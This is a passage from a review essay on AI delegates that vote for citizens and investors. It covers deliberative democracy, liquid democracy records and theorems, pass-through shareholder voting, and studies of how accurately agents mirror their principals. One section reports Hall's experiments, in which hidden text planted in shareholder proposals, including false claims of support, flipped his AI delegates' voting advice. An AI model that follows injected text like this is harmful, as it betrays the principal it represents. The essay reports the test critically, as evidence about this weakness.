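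Delegates might even help bring about the state he wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, suggests that many problems of political oversight would go away if everyone had an AI actively representing their political interests. The notes also argue that if AIs do what their owners ask, people will still own the companies and run the governments, so power is more likely to collect in the hands of a few investors, executives and officials. That is an important correction to the claim that *humanity* would lose control, but ordinary citizens would still lose power.

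Krier's bargains also depend on courts and legislatures, and Krier counts on agents to improve those institutions. Kulveit thinks individual agents are not enough, and the people who want to weaken those institutions will have agents too.

Kulveit also writes, without developing the point, that economic solutions to gradual disempowerment ignore where human preferences come from. A delegate takes Marta's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, but a culture increasingly produced by AI could change them. Deliberative democrats have long made a similar complaint about elections.

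### What a stand-in misses

Deliberative democrats think a decision is legitimate because of the reasoning that led to it, and that adding up people's preferences isn't enough. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists what this requires. People need relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak. They should aim at the common good, and they must be willing to change their minds when they hear a better argument.

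Suppose Marta's city let delegates vote on the bus line. Her delegate weighs the sales tax against the benefit to her shop and votes yes. At a public meeting, she might have heard from a hospital cleaner who walks home for an hour because the last bus leaves before her shift ends, and from a pensioner who already struggles to afford groceries. Perhaps she would still have voted yes, but she might have done it for the cleaner's sake, or asked the council to exempt food from the tax. If the pensioner lost, he would have heard the reasons from people he sees around town.

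There is evidence that meetings can work this way, at least when someone organises them well. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) review studies in which participants in structured discussions learned facts about the issue, moved towards more considered positions, disliked their opponents less and became readier to accept decisions they had opposed. Most of these discussions were carefully run events with trained facilitators. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary town hall meeting favours people with free evenings and loud voices.

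Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, apply this tradition to delegates. They name six things democracy is good for: treating citizens as equals, authorising those in power, letting people exercise civic virtue, reconciling opposed interests, changing people's preferences through contact with others, and making intelligent decisions. Their case against delegates concerns the last four.

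They say bluntly that nobody can develop civic virtue by handing politics to an AI agent. They also point out that a model that predicts votes from an old survey assumes people's views don't change. Its designers could correct that by consulting people repeatedly, but the designers could not give Marta the experience of seeing the tax from the pensioner's point of view. A very good delegate might predict how she would vote after meeting him, and vote that way, but her own views about pensioners would stay the same.

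Their point about reconciling interests is weaker. They argue that people will accept a decision that goes against them if they can see how it was reached, as they can with a majority vote, but that nobody can inspect how a language model reaches its verdict. This is a good reason not to let one model read everybody's opinions and announce the general will. But if each citizen's delegate casts one vote and officials count the votes, the rule is still majority voting. The only reasonable doubt left to the losers would be whether the delegates voted as their citizens wanted.

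As for intelligent decisions, Lazar and Manuali ask whether delegates would think as differently from one another as people do. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century argument for trusting majorities on questions that have a right answer, assumes that voters decide independently. If 101 voters do so and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 delegates run on the same model and all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, which is no better than asking one of them. Lazar and Manuali add that political conflict brings out information people would otherwise keep to themselves, and that new ideas come from people who are active in public life. A delegate working from its principal's existing views would be unlikely to produce new ideas.

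They admit that politicians often represent their voters badly and that agents could surely follow people's preferences more faithfully, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they think having AI agents as political representatives is, in general, a bad idea.

### AI that helps people deliberate

Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to support active citizens without replacing them. It could prompt reflection with questions, summarise thousands of comments and keep discussions civil, while participants reach their own conclusions. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and recommend a policy, usually have only 50 to 200 members, and much of their cost comes from the trained staff they need. Software could do some of the staff's work for far more people.

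In an early example, people still did the talking themselves. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The user could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak, but neither changed position on the policy.

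The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it and tested it on 5,734 people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains the procedure:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
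2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winner, or the top few.
4. The participants rank what they see and write criticisms of the statement that comes first.
5. The machine uses the criticisms to write new statements, the participants rank those too, and at the end they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

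One question takes about fifteen minutes. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. That lead is modest, but the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The groups ended up less divided than they began. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more weight. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the British population, produced similar results.

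A human mediator could not combine a thousand opinions. The machine's defenders suggest seating a thousand residents at a hundred virtual tables of ten, finding a common statement for each table, combining those statements in groups of ten, and then combining the results. Residents could check the statements at every stage. This is still a proposal, and large summaries are known to obscure or omit concerns that few people raise. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of them warnings about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool may file those under "community impact" or drop them.

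Two features of the Habermas Machine complicate the case against delegates. First, the people in the experiments never spoke to one another, yet their views moved closer together. Written reasons can therefore have some of the effects that deliberative democrats credit to meetings, and Marta's delegate could bring her the pensioner's reasons too. Second, the model that predicts each person's ranking is in effect a small delegate, which votes for its principal dozens of times before she sees anything. This is presumably acceptable because she can then read the result and object. Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI that finds agreement in what people have already said, and they warn that AI that writes the agreement itself, as the Habermas Machine does, may start to replace deliberation.

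In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) treat civic competence as a skill acquired through practice, and use predictions to train it. In their experiment, 44 students tried to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers that would win as much support as possible. Software predicted how 90 people, whom an AI had interviewed earlier, would react to each draft. Only some students could also click on the interviewees and hear them explain their views in their own voices. Those students reported understanding other perspectives better, and they acknowledged more of them in their policies. The sample is small and the improvement in understanding is self-reported. Still, the results suggest that people learn more from hearing the reasons for others' views than from seeing only a forecast of how they will vote.

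Not all critics of delegates like these alternatives. Lazar and Manuali argue that participants in such experiments are like a jury, calmly discussing matters that mostly don't affect them, and that almost any method would look good under those conditions. Real politics involves money, power and people who dislike each other. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to moderate online discussion, reorder social media feeds, translate, and help people navigate government services. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, which is hard to do when the participants never meet.

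### The defenders' replies

One reply is that most people don't deliberate now. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that voters' unwillingness to spend time on deliberation is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of moderators. Busy people already leave local government to a few, as Hall complained. A nurse who works nights would probably not take part at all without a delegate, so it is unfair to judge her delegate against an ideal assembly.

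Defenders can also point out that human representatives already stand in for people. Burke's voters did not hear the debates in Westminster either, and he was proud of deciding for them. If one politician may represent a hundred thousand people whose views he knows from a few surveys and letters, it seems odd to forbid software that has asked each of them. This reply is good but incomplete, because members of a parliament argue with one another in public, and voters can watch them and vote them out. A delegate that votes silently from a phone makes no argument that its principal's neighbours can hear.

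The objection also matters more when the delegate does more. It barely applies to Hall's watchdog, but it is a serious problem for Lavi's parliament of agents. It has little force in most markets, because few people think that dealing with a subscription company themselves improves their character. A tenants' union may be an exception. Its long meetings take time, but they are also where forty households find out whether they can trust each other to refuse the rent increase.

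### What the two sides disagree about

Some of this is a disagreement about values. No experiment can tell Marta whether she owes her neighbours her own attention or only a vote that reflects her views. But the hopeful writers and their critics also expect different things to happen, and evidence can help with those:

- When people may pass their votes to others, do the votes go to those who know more, or do they pile up with a few who are merely popular?
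- How often does a delegate choose what its principal would choose, especially on new questions and for people whose views are unusual?
- When delegates deliberate with each other, do they change position for reasons their principals would accept? They might instead drift towards whatever their shared model favours.
- Do people with delegates stop going to meetings they would otherwise have attended? If delegates mainly speak for those who were silent, the legitimacy objection loses much of its force.
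- How much does a stronger agent take from a weaker one, and does its advantage level off as both improve?
- Can the delegates of people with different aims stay together when the other side offers some of them a separate deal?
- Can a provider or a government steer people's delegates without their noticing? Both the market case and the political case assume a loyal delegate.
- If companies and states no longer need people's work, what can people still withhold? Kulveit's argument is most serious if the answer is very little, because a delegate would then be negotiating for someone the other side can afford to ignore.

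## What delegated voting has shown so far

The longest record of delegated voting comes from people who handed their votes to other people. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1884 that elected candidates could pass their votes on to one another, and political parties have tried liquid democracy with software since the early 2000s. Their experience helps to show whether people delegate to those who know more or whether a few delegates accumulate many of the votes. It is an imperfect guide to personal AI delegates because a human delegate follows her own opinion and may hold hundreds of votes, while Marta's software is supposed to follow Marta's opinion and holds only her vote.

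### How a vote travels

Suppose Marta's city let residents decide on the bus line this way. Marta passes her vote to Dev, a neighbour who reads council papers. Dev trusts Ana, a retired transport planner, so he passes his own vote to her, and Marta's goes with it. Ana now casts three votes, although Marta may never have heard of her. If Dev then decides to vote himself, he casts two votes, his own and Marta's, and Ana casts one. Marta can take her vote back whenever she likes.

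If Ana had passed her vote to Marta, the delegations would have formed a loop and nobody would have cast the three votes. LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for liquid democracy, ignores delegations in such a loop. It lets members delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue, and it makes every vote public. Members can therefore check how their delegates vote, but they give up the secret ballot.

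### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

The largest test was in Germany's Pirate Party, which campaigned for looser copyright law and adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 to find out what its members wanted. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The system had 13,836 registered users, who cast about 499,000 votes on 6,517 proposals. Only 3,658 users voted more than ten times.

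Pirate Party members made 14,964 delegations. Most voters received none, and only 38 ever held more than a hundred. These "super-voters" worried many members, so Kling and colleagues recounted every vote without the delegations, and 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Super-voters could often have decided a vote alone, but on average they overturned the result in only about a third of those cases. Kling and colleagues suspect that super-voters held back because everyone could see how they voted and could withdraw a delegation at once, but warn that nothing guarantees this restraint will last.

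Delegation may also have kept the party from eventually rejecting nearly every proposal. New members approved about 80% of the proposals they voted on, but their approval fell below half as they gained experience, while a proposal typically needed two thirds to pass. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast on these members' behalf, approval levelled off at around 70%.

Before choosing their delegates, the Pirates had voted the same way as them 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two members picked at random. They evidently chose delegates for reasons other than shared views, perhaps because they wanted better judgement than their own or because the delegate was well known. A personal AI delegate would not have to be very accurate to reflect its user's views better than these human delegates did.

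Activity surged after the party won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin in 2011. Later that year, members used the system to prepare proposals for a national congress. After the congress, they argued about whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many stopped using it. Delegations had also become more concentrated over time. Super-voters rarely changed a result, but the suspicion that they could may have helped drive people away.

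### Platforms that few people used

In November 2012, the district of Friesland in northern Germany launched LiquidFriesland, which offered the same software to all residents aged 16 and over. By the following May, the district had sent out 706 access codes, and 473 people had activated theirs. On average, about 22 people voted on each proposal from citizens and 28 on each proposal from the administration. The local Christian Democrats wanted at least 100 to 200 regular voters before they would agree to continue. The head of the district replied that a democracy shouldn't cancel a right because few people exercise it. Activity had stopped by April 2015, and a year later the district closed the platform, then reopened it as a page for suggestions and complaints.

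With 25 voters, it hardly matters who delegates to whom. Councillors promised to take the results into account, but state law made those results only advisory, so residents had little reason to log in. Siddarth sees the same weakness in public consultation, where nobody has to act on the answers.

Demoex, a local party in the Stockholm suburb of Vallentuna, held a council seat from 2002 to 2014, and its councillor voted as members decided online. But one seat seldom decides anything. The company that made the party's software went bankrupt, and Demoex later joined two other parties to form the Direct Democrats. Flux, in Australia, promised that voters would control its members of parliament through a similar platform. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) calls this promise "wily". Flux never won a seat, so the promise was never tested.

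Liquid democracy saves people the work of studying an issue, but they still have to log in and find someone to trust. An AI delegate that already knows the person it represents could spare them both tasks, though it could not make Friesland's council follow the result.

### Why delegating to an expert can make a group worse

One of the Pirates' super-voters, a linguistics professor in Bamberg, collected so many votes that *Der Spiegel* said his vote was "like a decree". Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) mention him in *Liquid Democracy* as a real example of the danger they study. In their model, voters choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and each voter has a fixed probability of choosing correctly.

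The 101 independent voters from the Condorcet example, each right 60% of the time, reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9, so a wrong majority occurs only when the result is about two standard deviations below average. If Ana, who is right 80% of the time, replaces one voter and the other hundred delegate their votes to her, the group is right only 80% of the time. A more accurate voter now decides every vote, but nobody is left to outvote her when she is wrong. Kahng and colleagues call this a star, since all the votes point to the centre.

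Even twenty delegations are too many. Ana then has 21 votes, and when she is wrong, the group is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 people vote correctly, which happens 28% of the time. The group is therefore right in about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 86% of cases. A voter's ideal weight is proportional to the logarithm of her odds of being right. Ana's odds are 4 to 1 and everyone else's are 3 to 2, so she should count for ln 4 / ln 1.5, or about 3.4 ordinary voters, which means two or three people should delegate to her and the rest should vote themselves.

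Perhaps a cleverer rule could tell people when to delegate. Kahng and colleagues ask two things of such a rule:

- **Positive gain:** in some large groups, it must beat direct voting by a margin that doesn't shrink towards zero as the groups grow.
- **Do no harm:** whatever it loses compared with direct voting must shrink towards zero as groups grow.

They prove that no *local* rule can do both. A rule is local if each voter decides based only on whom she knows and which of them are better informed than she is. The result holds even though voters can delegate only to someone better informed, which ought to favour delegation.

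The proof starts from the fact that a rule can help only if it sometimes makes people delegate. Suppose it does so, with some probability, when a voter knows ten people and two of them are better informed. One can then construct an enormous electorate in which thousands of voters are in this position and all know the same two experts. If each expert is right 80% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, however large the electorate is. One can choose the rest of the electorate so that direct voting is almost always right, but by a modest margin. In that 4% of cases, the votes delegated to the experts overturn the correct result. No voter can foresee this, because she knows only that two of her friends are better informed.

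A central coordinator could keep delegated votes from concentrating in a few hands by capping the number anyone may hold. The cap that Kahng and colleagues use is severe. It has to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, and for a million voters that square root is less than four. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) studies a gentler approach, in which voters name several people they would accept and a coordinator chooses among them to limit the most votes any one person holds. Software that handled everyone's delegations could do this easily, but whoever ran it would decide where some people's votes went.

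### People delegate too much

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) make a more favorable theoretical case for delegation. They consider groups with some known experts and at least two other voters, whose accuracy ranges from 50% to the experts' level. They prove that, for a group of any size, some pattern of delegation beats having everyone vote and gives nobody a reason to depart from it. But voters must delegate sparingly. In a group of five, with one expert who is right 70% of the time, the others should delegate only when their own chance of being right is below about 54%, which happens roughly a fifth of the time. The group is then right 73.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everyone votes and 70% if everyone delegates to the expert.

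In one experiment, 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each participant got a hint and learned how reliable it was. Non-experts could delegate their votes in some rounds and abstain in others. They abstained about as often as was optimal, but delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have.

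The effect on the groups' decisions was too small to be statistically significant, because delegation and direct voting usually gave the same answer. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data 100,000 times and looked only at the decisions where the two methods gave different answers. Direct voting was right more often than delegation in about 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five, and in 67% of those with groups of fifteen.

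People may have delegated so much because they forgot that others were making the same comparison. A voter whose hint is 55% reliable would be right to delegate to an expert whose hint is 70% reliable if they were the only two voting. Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment without exact percentages to test whether these had encouraged the mistake. In this experiment, 550 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. Those in the delegation groups could pass their vote to someone who had recently scored in the top fifth. Delegation was still much more common than abstention. In the resampled data, direct voting did better in 87% of simulated experiments with groups of five, 97% with groups of fifteen and 95% with groups of 125.

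In the continuous liquid democracy that Krier imagines, agents would decide when to delegate a vote to an expert. They could be programmed to delegate rarely, which people in lab experiments evidently find hard. But how often an agent should delegate depends on how many others are delegating to the same expert, and Marta's agent would have that number only if somebody published the totals.

### The case for the defence

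The theorem about local rules concerns the worst possible electorate. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens in more ordinary ones. Ariel Procaccia, who helped prove the theorem, is a co-author.

In a model by Berinsky and colleagues, anyone may delegate to anyone. How likely a voter is to delegate depends on how well informed she is, and her choice of delegate can depend on how well informed the candidates are. Liquid democracy works in large groups if the largest share of votes held by one person becomes negligible as the group grows, and if delegation raises the average quality of the votes by some fixed amount. Berinsky and colleagues prove that several plausible patterns of behaviour almost always meet both conditions. In one, less informed people are more likely to delegate but choose their delegate at random. Even this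 helps, because the people who still vote are better informed than average, and the largest number of votes held by one person grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of voters.

Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments with 168 people, in groups whose members already knew one another. Before seeing a set of questions, such as which country a landmark is in, participants chose whether to answer the whole set themselves or delegate it to someone else in the group. They delegated 47% of the time. People who knew less tended to delegate more, and votes tended to go to people who knew more, but both correlations were weak (about 0.17 in magnitude). The researchers found no sign of a harmful concentration of votes in 31 of the 32 cases they checked. In one experiment, however, more than half the votes went to a single person.

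Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely overall to find the truth than direct voting, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the improvement was not statistically significant. A difference in who received the delegated votes helps reconcile the two sets of experiments. People delegated a great deal in both, but friends taking a quiz spread their votes over whoever they thought knew the subject, while participants in the box and dot experiments could delegate only to the one person in five labelled an expert. Delegation seems to do little harm as long as people disagree about whom to trust.

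### When everyone hears the same news

Berinsky and colleagues assume that voters make mistakes independently, which they admit is unrealistic. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*. In their model, people first delegate their votes. A public report, such as an audit or a piece of misinformation, then makes some voters more reliable and others less so. Whoever holds the votes casts them afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating to people who are better informed *on average* can make the group's decisions worse.

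In a hypothetical electorate of 10,000, half the voters ignore the news and are right 60% of the time. The other half follow it closely and are right 95% of the time if the news is accurate and 45% if it is misleading, which are equally likely. Because the news followers are right 70% of the time on average, each voter who ignores the news delegates to a different voter who follows it.

If the report is misleading and everyone votes directly, about 52.5% of the votes are right, which almost guarantees a correct majority in an electorate of this size. With delegation, only about 45% are right, and the group almost certainly gets it wrong. Direct voting would have succeeded under either report, while delegation fails half the time. Nobody holds more than two votes, so a cap on votes per person would not have helped. Personal AI delegates that all run on one model might likewise share mistakes,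 even if no votes were transferred.

The most cautious rule Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to someone who is better informed whichever report comes out. This keeps the guarantees of the simpler theory, but few people may qualify. Voters would also need a trustworthy way to identify them, a problem Gilbert and colleagues leave for later.

All of these theories assume that the question has a right answer, such as whether the bus line will stay within its budget. But whether the pensioner should pay more for groceries so that the cleaner can ride home is partly a conflict of interests, and a vote on that should count people's interests correctly. The difference matters for abstention, which did about as well as universal voting in the laboratory. The group loses little if a nurse who works nights abstains because she doesn't know which box holds the prize, but her interests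 go uncounted if she abstains on the bus line. A personal AI delegate is more useful to her in the second case, where the theorems about experts mostly don't apply.

### Votes that come with shares

Berinsky and colleagues suggest that corporate governance questions plausibly have right answers, since one can later check how a policy affected revenue. Much of the voting in this field is also already delegated. Most small investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote those shares. Under *pass-through voting*, the manager lets investors choose how to vote their portion. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced such programmes since 2021. Investors usually choose from a short menu of policies instead of voting on each proposal. A policy might follow standard governance advice, emphasise environmental and social goals, or reflect religious principles.

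*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's delegated voting pilot. One reason is that a single investor's stake is too small to change anything. Another is that the voting options bundle issues together, so someone who supports climate measures in general but not in the industry she works in has no suitable option.

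The figure is discouraging for anyone who expects people to set up AI delegates, because choosing a policy once takes less effort than teaching an agent your views. People who already have an agent for other purposes, as the millions of Muse users do, may be different, since they would only have to give it one more task.

Fulay and colleagues propose that each investor have an AI representative that learns her views from questionnaires, open-ended questions and perhaps a long interview. If investor i has put sᵢ into the fund, her voting weight is her share of the total:

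vᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Her representative reads a proposal and estimates the probability πᵢ that she would support it. The fund then adds up the weighted probabilities to get its investors' support:

v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ.

Suppose a fund has three investors with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their representatives put the probability of support at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Total support is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61, or 61%. If the fund instead rounded each probability to a yes or a no, only the first investor would count as a yes, and support would be 50%, a tie.

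If the probabilities are well calibrated, 61% is the better forecast of how the investors would have voted on average, because rounding treats someone who is 60% likely to say no as a certain no. But rounding gives each investor a definite vote she can look up and correct. Without rounding, the second investor's representative casts 40% of her vote for a proposal she would probably reject. The fund must also decide whether to split its shares 61 to 39 or vote them all in favour, in which case the minority's representatives have no effect on how the fund votes.

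The formula gives the first investor as much weight as the other two together. That is normal for a company, but it means that the vote would reflect the existing distribution of wealth even if delegates represented investors faithfully. Fulay and colleagues present all this as a proposal to test by comparing the representatives' predictions with investors' own votes on real proposals.

Large institutions are moving faster than individual investors. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for voting on $7 trillion of clients' assets, according to Hall's essay *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. Two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market for such advice, and Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might move the vote by 20 percentage points. JPMorgan had released few details when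 Hall wrote, but as he describes it, Proxy IQ is not a personal delegate. Somebody has to choose the principles it applies to all those shares, and those principles need not reflect the clients' own opinions.

Hall built two small versions, using Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. One was a personal delegate that learned his views on corporate governance. He tested it on a Microsoft shareholder proposal asking the company to publish a report on whether its AI endangers human rights. It advised him to vote no, for the reasons he would have given. He then added text to the proposal that the model could read but people couldn't see. The text falsely listed large investors and advisers as supporters, and the delegate switched to yes. It took him about ten minutes to find a way to change its advice.

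The other version imitated ISS. On 35 real proposals, it agreed with the firm's actual recommendations more than 90% of the time, but small changes in Hall's instructions shifted that rate noticeably. It was harder to mislead than his personal delegate, though he still got it to reverse its advice on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney by adding a section that called the subject a priority for institutional investors.

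These are one man's trials, and newer models may resist such tricks better. But the trials are evidence against Fulay and colleagues' description of AI representatives as "incorruptible". Hall now wants AI to be one adviser among several, and he doesn't plan to let his own delegate vote unsupervised again soon.

### Blockchain organisations

The wealthiest users of liquid democracy are among decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage shared funds on a blockchain and make decisions by online vote. Mooers and colleagues note that several DAOs control billions of dollars and let members delegate their votes. PolicyEd describes research on delegation in DAOs covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. As among the Pirates, the worry is that a few "superdelegates" will collect too much power, even though members can take their votes back. PolicyEd also points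 out that finding a well-informed person to delegate to may be as hard as becoming well informed yourself.

A personal AI delegate would spare members that search. DAOs are a natural place to try one because their members already vote online, often on many proposals a month. Hall reports that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for DAOs, but he gives no figures on how many members use them or how they vote.

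## Does a delegate decide as its principal would?

Before members of Germany's Pirate Party delegated their votes, they had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time. When thirty Stanford students trained AI agents to vote for them, the agents voted as the students did 62% of the time. The two groups voted on different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect an agent trained to copy one person to match that person clearly more often than a party colleague would.

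### Thirty students teach their agents

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, describes the Stanford test, which Hall ran in his class. Each student first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what the answers were for. In class, the students talked to an agent about how they vote. Software saved what they said in a file and added it to the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which then voted on the same ten proposals.

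A coin toss would match a student's vote half the time. Over 300 votes, luck would rarely move that average by more than about six points, so the agents' 62% is unlikely to be luck. But the only comparison reported is with a coin toss. If most of the class agreed on most proposals, an agent that knew nothing about its student might also have reached 62% by always picking the popular answer.

Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, independently, about one class in forty would have two or more perfect scores. So these two students probably taught their agents better than the rest, or had views that were easier to predict. One of them noticed after about twenty questions that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She asked it for ten rapid-fire questions she would find hard, and it moved on to gun control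 and healthcare. The other answered only a handful of questions, then had the agent ask about his values and told it to challenge his answers. The agent occasionally summarised what it had learned, so he could react. Both students directed the conversation towards what the agent had not yet learned. That seems a sensible way to teach an agent, though two students are not much evidence.

Other students' agents each got at least one vote wrong, though the students' methods sound just as good. One student gave long answers that spelled out his rules and their exceptions, and another had her agent read the newsletters she follows and write her a "constitution". The files also recorded the direction of a student's views better than their strength, which became clear when the same agents entered a simulated legislature.

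### Profiles, past choices and fine-tuning

Besides interviewing the principal, a provider can teach a delegate by giving the model a short profile of her or a record of her past choices. It can put this material into the model's instructions, as Hall's class did, or fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its internal parameters using many examples of people's choices.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), the Brazilian study that predicted strangers' policy choices, used fine-tuned models. It compares them with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. The models had evidently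 learned more than party loyalty, but they all predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives or centrists, and college-educated people's choices better than those of people without a college education.

Fine-tuning can also make a delegate too narrow. Fulay and colleagues, who propose AI shareholder representatives, warn that a model trained only on someone's environmental and social votes may do badly on other subjects.

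A delegate built from a person's past answers seems to work best when it is given the raw record. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built models of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. The models predicted new answers more accurately from a plain list of earlier questions and answers than from a written portrait of the person. Adding more answers improved the predictions, but the last quarter added little.

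### How good is 73%?

The most thorough test of interviews is Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their lives and their views on society. They also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and two weeks later they did the surveys and games again. An early version of the work, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. This is how often different methods picked a person's actual answer on the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire:

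| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

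People contradict themselves on about one question in five, so 79.5% is a fairer standard than 100%. The simulation with the interview and survey comes close to that standard at 72.8%, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 59.3%. The simulation covers about two thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency.

Demographic facts added about one point of accuracy, so a provider can't build a faithful delegate from a customer's age, race and party. Simulations built from those facts agreed with the person 61% of the time, but they agreed with a model told nothing about her 75% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person more often than with the uninformed model (73% against 64%). Those answers also narrowed the accuracy gap between people of different political views from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is no more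 than the gap in how consistently those people answered.

Marta may not need to spend two hours telling software about her life. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The simulations did much worse in economic games, where players divided money or decided whether to trust someone with it. Even with interviews, none came closer to the players' choices than guessing the average for everyone. The simulations leaned too far towards whatever earned the most money. So a delegate acting for Marta in a market could know her views on religion and government and still misjudge how hard she would press a landlord who once fixed her boiler on a Sunday.

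Other results from 2026 are less encouraging about how well agents can stand in for individuals. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about their work and had agents rate ideas for new AI products on their behalf. The agents' ratings resembled those of the group as a whole, but each agent's ratings did not match those of the person it represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, found that their average error was often low because their answers were close to what people in general would say.

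The choice of measure can hide this problem. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites models that were built from more than 500 answers per person and were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. But models did almost as well without any information about the person in a test by Peng and colleagues on the same group, which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe. They scored 74.8% with the full record, 74.6% with fourteen demographic facts and 73.4% with nothing. The scoring was generous, since a model that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 83% of the credit. Kinzinger and Hartmann's own best result, 78.8%, uses the same kind of score, so the higher number doesn't show that it was more accurate than Park and colleagues' 72.8%.

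People with unusual views probably lose the most from inaccurate delegates. Even with interview and survey data, Park and colleagues' simulations gave answers only 87% as spread out as those of real people. A delegate with this fault would act as if its principal's views were closer to the middle than they are, and the error would be largest for people furthest from the middle.

### Errors that lean one way

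Suppose all 100,000 voters in Marta's city vote on the bus line through delegates, and 52% of them would have voted yes. The delegates' average fidelity is 85%, so 15% of them vote the wrong way. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to have a delegate that gets them wrong, the yes vote is 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15, or 51.4%, and the bus line still wins. If all the mistakes turn a yes into a no, the average fidelity is still 85%, but only 37% of the votes are yes and the bus line loses.

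Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found systematically biased errors in how AI models predict people's votes. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, profiles of real Americans who had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The profiles included political ideology, which makes the task fairly easy. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but the predicted vote shares of some groups were off by ten percentage points or more.

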